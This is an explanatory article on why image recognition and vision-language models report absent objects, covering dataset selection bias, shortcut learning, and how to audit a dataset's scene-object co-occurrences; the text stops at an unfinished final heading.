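# Image recognition models that see absent objects because of the backgrounds in their training data

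## How a training set teaches a model to see absent animals

An image recognition model is a program that identifies what a picture shows. Developers collect pictures that people have labelled by hand, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output matches those labels. Models made this way sometimes report an animal or object in a picture that shows only the place where people usually photograph it. The mix of pictures in the collection can cause this error. If nearly every picture of a green hillside has a sheep in it, then within that collection a green hillside is good evidence of sheep.

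Janelle Shane, a research scientist in optics according to Nautilus, recorded two early cases in 2018. In March she wrote on her blog, AI Weirdness, that Microsoft Azure's image tagger, a commercial service that captions and tags photographs, had labeled pictures of empty green landscapes "sheep". She zoomed in on one picture, checked every speck and found no sheep. The service added the tag every time she gave it a landscape of that type. In June she tried Visual Chatbot, a research demo that answers typed questions about a picture, and its answers described animals among bare rocks. Its caption for a stick lying on dirt was "a bird is standing on a rock in the snow". To explain this, she wrote that most of the demo's training images have a bird, a person or some other animal in them, and that there may have been no pictures of just rocks.

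Both are informal tests of systems that are now old. Shane was collecting funny mistakes, and she didn't report how many pictures the systems got right or how often different things appeared in Azure's training pictures. Her explanation for the sheep is therefore only a plausible inference. So is her explanation for Azure's reputation for reporting giraffes everywhere, since she could cite only a "rumored overabundance" of giraffes in the original data.

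The training data for Visual Chatbot is better documented. *Visual Dialog* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2016) describes it as conversations about some 120,000 photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes with multiple objects in them. Bare rocks would be rare there, which fits Shane's explanation. A bias towards answering yes may be a second cause. Shane also noticed that the demo answered yes to almost any question of the form "Do ... have ...?", including one about whether rabbits had spaceships. *Visual Dialog* explains that older sets of questions about pictures encourage this bias because the people who wrote the questions could see the picture, and people ask whether there is a clock tower only when there is one. In one such set, VQA, answering yes to every question that begins "Do you see a", without looking at the picture, is right 87% of the time. The questioners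 for *Visual Dialog* worked without seeing the picture, which reduces the bias. But when the demo mistook a stick for a bird, it gave a full description rather than a yes to a leading question, so a habit of agreeing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Models, datasets and errors

A classifier assigns labels to a whole picture, such as "sheep" or "no sheep". Azure's keywords are this kind of output. An object detector also gives the position of each object, typically as a rectangle around it, which *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) calls a bounding box. A vision-language model, of which Visual Chatbot was an early example, takes an image and text and answers in text.

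A model learns from a training set of labelled pictures. Developers hold back a separate test set to measure how often the finished model is right on pictures it was not trained on. They often draw both sets from the same source, in which case the kinds of pictures missing from one are also missing from the other.

The target object is the object the model has to detect. A target-absent image is any image without that object. An empty image is a target-absent image that shows only a scene, with none of the objects the model has learned to label. If the target object is a sheep, a photo of a cow in a field is target-absent, but it is empty only if the model has no label for cows. A false detection occurs when the model classifies a target-absent image as containing the target object. A missed object is the opposite error, in which the model fails to detect a target object that is present.

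Researchers who study vision-language models call false detections object hallucinations, and systems newer than Azure's 2018 tagger also make them. In 2023 Shane gave InstructBLIP, then a fairly high-ranking model, a photograph of a spotless baby giraffe at a zoo fence. According to the AI Weirdness post *ai vs a giraffe with no spots*, the model's description included two chairs, a person in a grey shirt and a small pink umbrella, details she judged largely spurious. She called the experiment "very brief and entirely unscientific". *HII-DPO* (2026), a paper on a method for reducing such errors, makes a more deliberate comparison. Its case studies use photographs of scenes with one object removed. The vision-language model LLaVA-v1.5 repeatedly named the missing object, along with related items. These examples are also selected, but unlike in Shane's landscapes, the rest of each scene is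 the same as when the object was in it.

### One thousand views of a pasture

Even correctly labelled photographs can teach a model to see absent animals. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 views of pasture contain sheep. Photographers find sheep more interesting than empty grass, so they photograph 90 of the 100 views with sheep and only 10 of the 900 without.

| | With sheep | Without sheep | Total | Share with sheep |
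|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views in the world | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Pictures in the dataset | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0.9 |

The probability that a view of a field contains a sheep, P(sheep | field), is 0.1 in the world and 0.9 in the dataset. Every label in the dataset is correct, and the probability is distorted only because the photographers left out most views of fields without sheep.

A model could use only the grass and answer "sheep" for every picture of a field. The grass would then be a spurious cue, which is something the model uses as evidence for the target object even though it isn't part of that object. On field images from this dataset, the model would be right 90 times in 100, and it would score about the same on a test set from the same photographers. On the original 1,000 views, it would be right 100 times and wrong 900 times, because it would falsely detect sheep in every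 empty field. This kind of rule, which works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change, is called a shortcut.

The model was no better on empty fields inside the dataset, giving a false detection on all ten. The accuracy figure hides this because there were only ten, and it would hide even more in a larger collection. If the 100 field pictures were part of a collection of 10,000, and the rest showed neither fields nor sheep, the grass rule would be wrong on only 10 pictures and its accuracy would be 99.9%. A model that recognised the animal itself would be only a tenth of a percentage point more accurate. That difference provides little training signal for learning the animal instead of the grass, and networks tend to learn whatever in a picture predicts the label.

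The same calculation is shorter in odds, the ratio of the cases with sheep to the cases without. The true odds on a field are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. The photographers kept 90/100 of the views with sheep and 10/900 of the views without, and the first fraction is 81 times the second. This number is the selection ratio. Bayes' rule, applied to the event that a photographer keeps the picture, gives

odds in the dataset = odds in the world × selection ratio

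9 to 1 = (1 to 9) × 81

This equation doesn't include the size of the dataset. If the photographers return with ten times as many pictures, chosen in the same way, they will have 900 with sheep and 100 without, and the odds will still be 9 to 1. A learning algorithm will have more examples of empty fields to work with, but grass will predict sheep exactly as well as before. To match the true odds, the original dataset would need 810 pictures of empty fields alongside its 90 pictures of sheep.

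Few real models rely on the grass alone, but a model that also uses the animal's appearance can still be wrong. Suppose a boulder on the hillside looks like a pale blur, of a kind three times as common in pictures without sheep as in pictures with them. The true odds of sheep are 1 to 9, and the blur lowers them to 1 to 27, a probability below 4%. A model that has learned the dataset's odds of 9 to 1 lowers them only to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. It therefore makes a false detection even though it correctly weighs the blur as evidence against a sheep.

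In real collections, photographers have many reasons for keeping a picture, and the selection ratio differs from scene to scene. Usually nobody knows the ratio, because there is no record of the pictures that photographers didn't take or keep.

### Missing empty scenes and repeated backgrounds

The pasture dataset has another fault that the odds do not show. All 90 of its sheep stand on grass, so P(field | sheep), the share of sheep pictures with a field in the background, is 1. The rule "no grass, no sheep" therefore makes no errors in this dataset, but it will miss a sheep in a kitchen. This fault needs separate treatment from the lack of empty fields, which makes P(sheep | field) too high, because each fault can occur without the other and they lead to different errors.

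A model trained on few empty scenes is likely to detect objects that aren't there, and datasets have few such scenes because of how people collect the photographs. For COCO, Lin and colleagues searched the photo site Flickr for pairs of objects, such as "dog + car", and for scenes paired with objects. They wanted objects in their natural surroundings rather than the centred portraits that a search for "dog" alone returns, and the resulting images contain 7.7 labelled objects on average. Such searches are unlikely to return a scene with no objects. About 1,000 COCO images, 1% of the total, have none, according to Ultralytics' *Tips for Best YOLOv5 Training Results*, a guide to training a popular family of detectors. These are COCO's only examples of a field, beach, street or room without any of the objects it labels.

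Before COCO was released, Torralba and Efros (2011) asked in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* how a classifier could learn to find the boat itself when every boat in the dataset sits on water. They argued that it needs many images of rivers, lakes and seas without boats. These images belong to the negative set, the dataset's examples of what the object is not. If the negative set represents the rest of the world badly, the classifier may be overconfident.

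Torralba and Efros trained car detectors on six datasets in turn and tested each detector twice, once with negatives (pictures without cars) from its own dataset and once with negatives pooled from all six. They measured average precision, which falls when false detections rank above real cars. It fell from 67.6 to 53.8 for the detector trained on the dataset SUN09, and from 56.3 to 47.1 for the one trained on another, PASCAL. It did not fall for the detector trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of web images, and they attributed this to the variety of ImageNet's negatives. They did not test the boat case, and the pooled negatives differ from each dataset's own in many ways besides including empty scenes, so the experiment supports the general point about negatives more than the specific one about water.

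Detectors have changed a great deal since 2011, but this weakness remains. In *From COCO to COCO-FP*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) separate false detections caused by background clutter from missed objects, and find that these false detections stay high in better detectors while other kinds of error shrink. They added 3,772 ImageNet photographs with no COCO object in them to COCO's 5,000 validation pictures. The score of one strong detector, YOLOv9-E, dropped from 72.8 to 65.7 on a lenient version of average precision. They chose the added photographs because another detector had already failed on them, so the drop doesn't show how often detectors make errors on ordinary pictures. Many of the photographs also show a conspicuous lookalike, such as a dugong that detectors report as a bear, which makes them weaker evidence that scenery alone causes false detections.

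When a training set repeatedly shows an object against the same background, a model is likely to miss or misname that object, especially in a new setting. The background can be a type of place, as when nearly all the cows stand in pastures. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes a commercial tagger that identified a cow in an Alpine pasture with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, the tagger returned words such as "water" and "seashore", and "cow" was not among its top five labels. Similarly, in Shane's collection, sheep indoors were labelled as cats, sheep on leashes as dogs, and goats in trees as birds. Many of those examples came from NeuralTalk2, a different system from Azure.

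A training set can also repeat the exact same background. A camera trap, an automatic camera that biologists fix in one place to record wildlife, photographs the same bushes thousands of times. If coyotes pass one camera often and bobcats rarely, a model trained on its photos can learn to associate those bushes with coyotes. It can then mistake a bobcat there for a coyote, so it misses the bobcat and detects a coyote that isn't there. At a new camera, the model no longer has those bushes to rely on.

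COCO and camera traps have nearly opposite faults. Lin and colleagues limited repetition in COCO by downloading at most five photographs that any one photographer took within a short period, but their searches left out empty scenes. Camera traps take many empty pictures, because wind and rising heat trigger them, but these come from very few places. Adding photographs of sheep on new farms would not supply the missing empty fields, and adding empty pictures of one farm would not help a model to recognise sheep on another.

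Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten camera locations, with empty images as one of its classes. It mislabeled 21% of test pictures from those locations and 41% from new ones. When they removed the empty images, so that the classifier only had to name animals, the error rates were 19% and 41%. The extra errors at new locations therefore do not depend on having empty images in the data. The experiment cannot show how much empty images reduce false detections, because without them the test had no empty scenes in which the classifier could falsely detect an animal.

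## Why networks learn the scene along with the object

Most image recognition models are neural networks, which pass pixel values through layers of adjustable numbers called weights. If grass predicts sheep in the training set, a network can learn to use the grass, but a rule based on the animal would fit the labels at least as well. Whether the network learns the animal, the grass or a mixture depends partly on the pictures and partly on how training changes the weights.

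In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sort decision rules by the tests they pass. Most conceivable rules fail even on the training pictures. Some fit the training pictures only through accidents of that sample and fail on new pictures from the same source, which is called overfitting. A smaller group also works on new pictures from the same source. This group includes both the shortcuts and the intended rule, but only the intended rule still works when conditions change.

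"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate the two: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule, and the network learned location. It did well on test pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing when location no longer matched the object.

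The network's design also affects which cues it can use. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns at every position, could not have used location in this way. It can still detect grass wherever it appears. They attribute both a model's failure to recognise a cow on a beach and its report of a sheep on an empty hillside to the same reliance on background.

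### Why little pressure remains to learn the animal

Logistic regression is a very simple classifier, and its training works on the same principle as a network's. It multiplies each feature of a picture by a weight, adds the results into a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Gradient descent does this by changing each weight a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss. For one picture, the push on a weight is

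push = (1 − probability of the correct label) × feature × label

with the label equal to +1 for sheep and −1 for no sheep. A picture that the model already labels correctly with 99% probability therefore has almost no effect.

In a simple example, a model learns to detect sheep from 1,000 pictures, half of which contain them. It uses two features, "grass" and "animal", each equal to +1 when present and −1 when absent. The animal feature always matches the label. The grass feature matches it in 950 pictures but not in the other 50, which show 25 sheep away from grass and 25 fields without sheep. Both weights start at zero, so every probability is 0.5. If the grass weight grows first, while the animal weight stays at zero, it settles at about 2.94. The model then gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 in the 950 pictures and 0.05 in the other 50.

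| Pictures | Number | Push on the animal weight at the start | Push once the model has learned grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass matches the label | 950 | 950 × 0.5 = 475 | 950 × 0.05 = 47.5 |
| Grass does not match | 50 | 50 × 0.5 = 25 | 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 95 |

The total push towards learning the animal has dropped by 81%, although the animal is as good a predictor as before. Half of the remaining push comes from 50 pictures. If *e* is the share of exceptions, the fraction of the push that remains is 4*e*(1 − *e*), which is 19% here and would be 0.4% if one picture in 1,000 were an exception.

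*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) extended the analysis to a simplified neural network with two interacting features, and proved that strengthening the dominant feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. In an accompanying experiment, a network with 500 hidden units separated two groups of points on a plane. It used both the horizontal and vertical directions when no straight line could divide the groups. After a slight shift let a straight line divide them, the network used only the horizontal direction, and neither longer training nor several standard remedies for overfitting changed this.

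One reason the grass weight would grow first is the size of its feature, since a background usually covers more of a photograph than the animal does. Training changes a weight in proportion to the size of its feature, and the weight's effect on the score is also proportional to that size. A feature ten times as large can therefore move the score 100 times as fast.

The arithmetic above explains only why the animal weight is slow to overtake the grass weight. The remaining push of 95 is all towards the animal, so with enough training the animal weight would still overtake it. The shortcut can survive only if the model has another way to get the exceptions right. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the model can memorise them.

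In one experiment, researchers trained logistic regression on 1,000 artificial examples with 300 features each. One feature always matched the label. Another, ten times as large, matched it 90% of the time, and the remaining 298 were random noise. The model labelled every training example correctly. But on test examples where the large feature matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. Because the noise differs between examples, the model could fit the training examples where the large feature was wrong by putting weight on their particular noise, which didn't help on new examples. A network could do the same with photographs, correctly labelling the one training photo of a sheep in a kitchen by memorising that kitchen.

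According to Puli and colleagues, the result occurs because this training approaches the smallest set of weights that puts every example at least a fixed distance on the correct side of the boundary. A large feature needs only a small weight, so using the shortcut and memorising its exceptions can take smaller weights overall than using the feature that is always right.

### Which cues a network picks up

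Large cues are easy to learn, and so are simple ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a cue's simplicity as the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes by that cue alone. Training tends to find the simplest rule that works, which is called simplicity bias. In their example of telling swans from bears, colour needs only a simple boundary but fails on polar bears, while shape is nearly always right but needs a complicated one.

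To test how strong the bias is, the researchers joined pairs of small pictures into single images. Images in one class had a handwritten 0 above a car, and those in the other had a handwritten 1 above a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. They then tested trained networks on images with one half swapped at random. Swapping the digits reduced the accuracy of four well-known types of network to chance, while swapping the vehicles did not affect it. The vehicles were learnable, since one of the four types reached 95.4% accuracy on them alone.

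The bias toward simple features persisted even when they were less accurate. On artificial data, Shah and colleagues gave networks a simple feature that was right 95% of the time and several complex features that were always right. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95%. Without it, the same kinds of network learned the complex features and scored 100%.

It is less clear how far this applies to photographs. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that backgrounds are simple in this sense, but there is no obvious way to count straight pieces for a pasture. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the early demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports no consensus on what "simple" means, and *Deciphering Shortcut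 Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports no unified definition of a shortcut feature.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated a feature's predictivity from its availability, which earlier work tended to mix. Predictivity is the probability that the feature, used alone, gives the correct label. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. They generated data in which they could vary each independently, and compared every trained model with the statistically best classifier for the same data. When two cues are correlated, the best classifier may use both, so they counted a model's reliance on a cue as shortcut bias only to the extent that it exceeded the best classifier's.

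When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. If it was available enough, they relied on it even when it was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues found the same thing with images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. They made the circle more available by making it bigger, and ResNet-18, a common image classifier, relied too much on it even when the square was the better guide. The researchers suggest that this is why networks can rely more on backgrounds, which cover more pixels, than on objects.

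They also ran tests on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water behind them. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy fell on pictures where bird and background disagreed, much further than it would for the statistically best classifier. Accuracy on such pictures rose when they made the bird larger, removed patches of the background or took away the background's colour. This is better evidence that availability matters for scenery than the circles and squares were, because changing the scenery changed the result.

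Hermann and colleagues found little shortcut bias in linear models. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a linear network has none, while a network with ReLU units, a standard non-linear component, does. This seems to contradict Puli and colleagues, whose linear model failed. The data probably explain the difference. Hermann and colleagues built each input from the two features alone, so a linear model had no noise it could use to memorise exceptions, whereas Puli and colleagues included 298 noise features.

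Work from 2026 connects the theory more closely to the make-up of the training set. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, treat the data as clusters of similar examples, such as a large cluster of sheep on grass and a small one of sheep elsewhere. In a linear network, the features of large clusters are learned faster and also count for more after training. If the centres of the clusters lie in unrelated directions, the final weight on a cluster's direction is, ignoring its sign,

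weight = share × distance / (spread + share × distance²)

Here the share is the cluster's fraction of the data, the distance is how far its centre lies from zero, and the spread is the average variation within clusters. If the distance and spread are both 1, a cluster with 47.5% of the pictures gets a weight of 0.32 and one with 2.5% gets 0.024. If the spread is only 0.001, the weights are almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.96. The size of a cluster therefore matters most when its members vary, as photographs do. Lim and colleagues derived this for squared-error loss rather than cross-entropy, but they report similar behaviour in ResNet-18. They also found that the bias can remain when training limits how far examples lie from the boundary, so the mechanism Puli and colleagues describe can't be the only one.

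A network can also come to rely on a spurious cue without memorising exceptions. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a two-layer network that receives fresh examples at every step, so it has no fixed set of exceptions to memorise. The correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, which neither input reveals alone. A third input, the spurious cue, matches the label in most examples. The network learns the cue first, and exponentially fast. Its confident answers on the majority then suppress the learning of the true rule, much as in the table above. If exceptions are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions, even with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule without the cue.

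More exceptions can change the outcome. In one simulated run with 10% exceptions, the true rule stayed suppressed. In other runs with enough exceptions, some of the network's units began to pick up the true rule after about 500 steps, while others kept using the cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this part of their evidence preliminary, and their inputs are strings of plus and minus ones rather than pictures. Still, the results suggest that adding empty fields to a training set can teach a network to recognise sheep without erasing what it learned about grass.

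### The dumbbell with an arm

A network can learn a companion object as part of a class, just as it can learn a background. *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), describes a way to see this. They started with random noise and repeatedly altered it to raise a trained network's score for a chosen class, while keeping neighbouring pixels correlated as they are in photographs. For "dumbbell", this produced dumbbells with a muscular arm attached. They suggested that the network may never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

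The images are good evidence that an arm raised the dumbbell score, but not that the network would report a dumbbell in a picture of an arm alone. If the training set has thousands of arms without dumbbells, the likelier error is to miss a dumbbell lying on the floor, like the sheep in the kitchen. A network that was never shown arms and dumbbells apart had no information for separating them. A commentary in The Conversation, which compared the result to believing that cherries occur only on top of ice cream sundaes, therefore goes too far in concluding that such a network lacks the capacity to tell a usual companion from a necessary part.

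### Classifiers that must name something

An empty scene causes a further problem for a classifier with a fixed list of classes. Such a classifier usually scores each class and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the probabilities always add up to 1. If the list has no entry for "none of these", all of the probability goes to objects, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score, however poor the match.

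Suppose a model chooses between sheep, dog and car, and gives an empty field scores of −3, −5 and −6. Softmax turns these into 84%, 11% and 4%. Scores of 2, 0 and −1 would give exactly the same percentages, because softmax uses only the differences between scores. A high probability for "sheep" may therefore mean only that the field looks even less like a dog or a car. Rejecting answers below a cutoff such as 80% would not prevent this error.

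A model that gives each class its own yes-or-no probability can reject them all. The logistic formula turns the same three scores into 4.7%, 0.7% and 0.2%. But if the model has learned grass as a cue for sheep and its sheep score is 2, the probability is 88%, and it makes a false detection even though it could have rejected every class. The list of classes and the shortcut are thus separate causes of false detections, and removing one leaves the other. A "none of these" class also needs training pictures, like the empty images that Beery and colleagues included for camera traps.

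Mordvintsev and colleagues illustrate how training limits what a network can detect. They had a network trained mostly on animals exaggerate whatever it detected in a photograph of clouds, and the clouds turned into creatures such as a "Camel-Bird" and a "Dog-Fish". The procedure magnifies faint resemblances by feeding each altered picture back into the network, so the results don't measure how often the network would misclassify an ordinary sky.

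### When the background is legitimate evidence

Relying on the scene is arguably not always a fault, because objects occur more often in some places than others, and a recogniser that ignored this would lose information. People use surroundings too. Geirhos and colleagues cite experiments in which people react faster to objects in expected surroundings, though removing the surroundings affects people's answers much less than a network's. Those comparisons concern objects that are present, so they don't show how often people see absent ones. *Gradient Starvation* also argues that neglecting weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature stays reliable in use.

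Puli and colleagues distinguish tasks in which the background adds information that the object's appearance doesn't provide from tasks in which the object alone determines the label. In the second kind, the background adds nothing once the model has recognised the object. The same photograph collection can contain both cases, because a sheep may fill the frame or be a few pale pixels near the horizon.

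Bayes' rule shows how much the background should count. The background sets the starting odds that an object is present, and the visible evidence multiplies those odds. Suppose boats appear in 80% of harbour pictures and 5% of lake pictures, which gives odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 19. If a faint speck on the water is three times as common in pictures with boats as in pictures without them, it raises the probability of a boat to 92% in the harbour but only 14% on the lake. A model that has learned the harbour's odds is right to report a boat there, but if it applies the same odds to the lake, it will report a boat that is probably absent.

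The scene hardly matters when the view is clear. If the visible shape is 10,000 times as common with a boat as without one, the probability of a boat is above 99.8% in both places. If a clear view of bare water is 10,000 times as common without a boat as with one, the probability is only 0.04%, even with the harbour's high odds. Context can therefore justify relying on the scene to judge a doubtful speck, but not reporting a boat on plainly empty water.

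Using the background is correct only if two conditions hold. The object must appear in that kind of scene as often in use as it did in the training data, and the model must give the background no more weight than is justified given what it can see of the object. Photographers' choices often break the first condition, as they did with the empty pastures. The Waterbirds experiment shows that training can break the second, since the networks relied on the background more than its frequency justified.

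## Counting what a dataset shows and what it leaves out

Before training a model, a developer can audit the dataset for missing empty scenes and repeated backgrounds by counting which things appear together in the labelled pictures. Every picture needs labels for its scene and the objects in it.

### How to run the audit

The developer begins by listing the target objects and deciding what counts as each one. For COCO-FP, Liu and colleagues wanted ImageNet pictures without any COCO object, so they had to rule out about 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes before looking at any pictures. Some of these classes, such as "banana", are in both datasets. Others belong to a broader COCO class, as ducks belong to "bird". Still others are similar enough to a COCO class to cause disagreement, as a compass is to a clock. A developer who skips this step may count pictures of ducks as pictures without birds.

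The next step is to list every scene where people will use the model, even those missing from the dataset, because the audit can't reveal a gap for a scene that isn't on the list. The list should also include companion objects and activities. In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) edited photographs to remove one of two things that usually appear together, such as the wheels under a skateboard, and asked vision-language models about the missing thing. A language model then sorted the wrong answers by apparent cause, attributing 34.8% to the scene, 33.2% to an activity in the picture, and 26.9% to a visible object whose usual part or partner was missing. These shares are rough because the sorting relied on the tested models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached their answers. But the shares suggest that a list of places alone would miss many spurious cues.

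The developer then counts the pictures for every combination of scene and object, including pictures of the scene without the object. This invented dataset has 1,000 pictures, each showing one scene.

| Scene | Pictures | With bird | Without bird | With car | Without car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird feeder | 100 | 96 | 4 | 0 | 100 |
| Street | 400 | 24 | 376 | 380 | 20 |
| Beach | 200 | 60 | 140 | 10 | 190 |
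| Kitchen | 300 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 | 820 | 390 | 610 |

The last step is to flag the cells that are empty or nearly empty. Only four pictures show a feeder without a bird, so a model could learn to report a bird at every feeder. No picture shows a bird in a kitchen, so a model may miss one that has flown in. No picture shows a car in a kitchen either, but that gap needs no correction because most real kitchens don't contain cars. Which gaps matter depends on how the model will be used. For example, people rarely photograph an empty feeder, but a camera pointed at a feeder all day will record it empty for hours.

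A cutoff for flagging cells should include a minimum number of pictures as well as a percentage. Four pictures are too few even for testing, because each error changes the measured rate of false detections by 25 percentage points.

The totals can hide these gaps. The invented dataset has 820 pictures without birds, but only 4 of them show a feeder. The same can happen in COCO. According to Ultralytics, 4,803 of COCO's 118,287 training pictures contain a cell phone, so about 96% are target-absent images for a phone detector. But we can't tell from that figure how many of them show an empty hand held to an ear.

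### Measuring how strongly two things go together

A conditional frequency is the share of pictures with one thing that also contain another. In the invented dataset, P(bird | feeder) is 96/100, or 0.96, and P(feeder | bird) is 96/180, or 0.53.

A high conditional frequency doesn't always mean that the scene is informative. If 96% of all the pictures had a bird, finding birds in 96% of the feeder pictures would be unremarkable. Lift corrects for this by dividing the conditional frequency by the object's overall frequency:

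lift = P(bird | feeder) / P(bird) = 0.96 / 0.18 = 5.3

Birds are therefore 5.3 times as common in the feeder pictures as in the whole dataset. A lift of 1 means that the scene makes no difference, and a lift below 1 means that the object is rarer there than elsewhere. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is the logarithm of lift, usually to base 2:

PMI = log₂(5.3) = 2.4

PMI is zero when the scene makes no difference to how often the object appears. It rises by one each time the object's frequency in the scene doubles and falls by one each time it halves. For an empty cell, such as birds in kitchens, lift is zero and PMI is minus infinity, so the developer has to handle these cells separately or add a small number to every count.

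| Pair | Share of the scene's pictures with the object | Share of the object's pictures with the scene | Lift | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and feeder | 0.96 | 0.53 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Car and street | 0.95 | 0.97 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Bird and street | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.33 | −1.6 |

A model that reported a car on every street would be right almost as often as one that reported a bird at every feeder. But the lift for cars is less than half as high, because cars are common in the dataset and lift can't exceed 1 divided by the object's overall frequency. For cars that limit is 2.6. Ranking pairs by lift alone would therefore place many common objects too low. P(object | scene) is better for finding likely false detections, with lift used to check that the scene adds information.

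Lift also exaggerates coincidences. If the dataset had only one picture of a squirrel, and it was taken at a feeder, the lift for squirrels and feeders would be 10, almost twice the figure for birds. Requiring a minimum count avoids this. Zhou and colleagues likewise used both absolute frequency and the probability of co-occurrence to choose which objects to erase.

The two conditional probabilities for a pair of objects can be very different. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 pictures contain a person and 20 contain a tie, and 19 of the ties appear with a person. P(tie | person) is only 0.03, so a developer who looked only at that figure would ignore the pair. But P(person | tie) is 0.95, because only one picture shows a tie without a person. A model trained on this dataset could report a person in a picture of a tie on a hanger, or fail to recognise the tie.

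The developer should screen for such pairs using the larger of the two conditional frequencies. This is the number of pictures with both things divided by the number with the rarer thing, here 19/20, so it is high whenever the rarer thing seldom appears without the other. For this pair, the average of the two frequencies is 0.49 and lift is only 1.6. The developer still needs both frequencies for each flagged pair because they point to different errors, since in this dataset a tie is strong evidence of a person but not the reverse.

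These statistics describe the data and can't show whether a trained model relies on the cue. *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories* (2018) describes a more direct test. For each of COCO's 80 categories, the researchers made a separate set of masked pictures by painting every object of that category grey in 5,000 COCO pictures. They then measured how much detectors' accuracy fell. The 80 categories form 3,160 pairs, and an audit can narrow down which ones to examine closely.

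### Negative set bias

Torralba and Efros used the term "negative set bias" for a dataset whose negative examples, which show what an object is not, poorly represent the rest of the world. They distinguished it from bias in how pictures are selected for a collection, how photographers frame their subjects, and how people name what they see. They thought negative set bias received the least attention of the four.

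The experiment with pooled negatives also tested person detectors and found that the problem was not limited to the car detectors described earlier. Average precision for people fell from 67.4 to 52.2 for the detector trained on SUN09, from 68.6 to 58.0 for LabelMe and from 53.8 to 42.6 for PASCAL. It again did not fall for ImageNet. However, the detectors scored rectangles within pictures, so the results are little evidence of how a classifier would treat a whole scene with no person or car in it.

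An audit can identify a dataset that plainly has too few negatives to make a classifier learn the boat instead of the water, such as one with no pictures of open water without a boat, but it cannot confirm that a dataset has enough. Torralba and Efros did not test for this because it would take huge amounts of labelled negative data. An audit also cannot compare the dataset with the world itself, since any sample of the world would be another dataset with its own biases. The developer therefore has to base the list of scenes on knowledge of where the model will be used.

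One way to fill a gap is to borrow negatives from other datasets. Another is to run existing algorithms on a large unlabelled collection, keep the pictures in which they detect the object, and remove by hand any that actually contain it. Torralba and Efros credit this method to Mark Everingham and warn that it produces a dataset biased against those algorithms. Liu and colleagues chose the COCO-FP test pictures in much the same way, keeping those in which a detector reported a COCO object with a confidence above 0.3 and checking each by hand.

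*A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) attributes negative set bias to each dataset having its own set of categories. When a classifier learns from a fixed list of classes, its negative examples for one class are the pictures of all the others. The choice of classes therefore matters even for a class whose own pictures have no flaws.

### What COCO and ImageNet contain

COCO appears to have few empty scenes. Of its 123,287 pictures for training and validation, 1,069 (0.9%) have no labels, in line with Ultralytics' figure of about 1,000. Dataset Ninja, a site that publishes summaries of datasets, lists 41,739 of all 163,957 pictures (25%) as having no labels, but 40,670 of those are the test set, whose labels COCO's organisers keep private.

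COCO defines 91 classes but uses only 80, according to Voxel51's guide to the dataset, *COCO-2017*. Lin and colleagues did not outline the other 11, which include doors, windows, desks and shoes, because they were too common, too rare or too easy to confuse. A photograph of a desk by a window can therefore count as empty for a model trained on COCO.

ImageNet has far more classes for animals than for landscapes. Luccioni and Rolnick (2023), in *Bugs in the Data*, counted 398 animal classes among the 1,000 in the widely used version, ImageNet-1k. Of these, 269 are wild animals, 127 are domestic breeds and two are extinct. Only about ten classes are natural landscapes, such as "alp", "seashore" and "valley". Every class has 50 validation pictures, so about 40% of the validation set has an animal label and about 1% has a landscape label.

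For an ImageNet classifier, the negative examples for "sheep" are mostly other animals and man-made objects. They help it tell a sheep from a goat, but are much less useful for telling a sheep from an empty hillside. The variety of ImageNet's negatives did help its detectors in the 2011 experiment, but a wider range of objects doesn't add empty scenes. Even the landscape pictures may not be empty, because each ImageNet picture has only one label, and a picture labelled "seashore" can have a dog in it.

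### Questions about things that are in view

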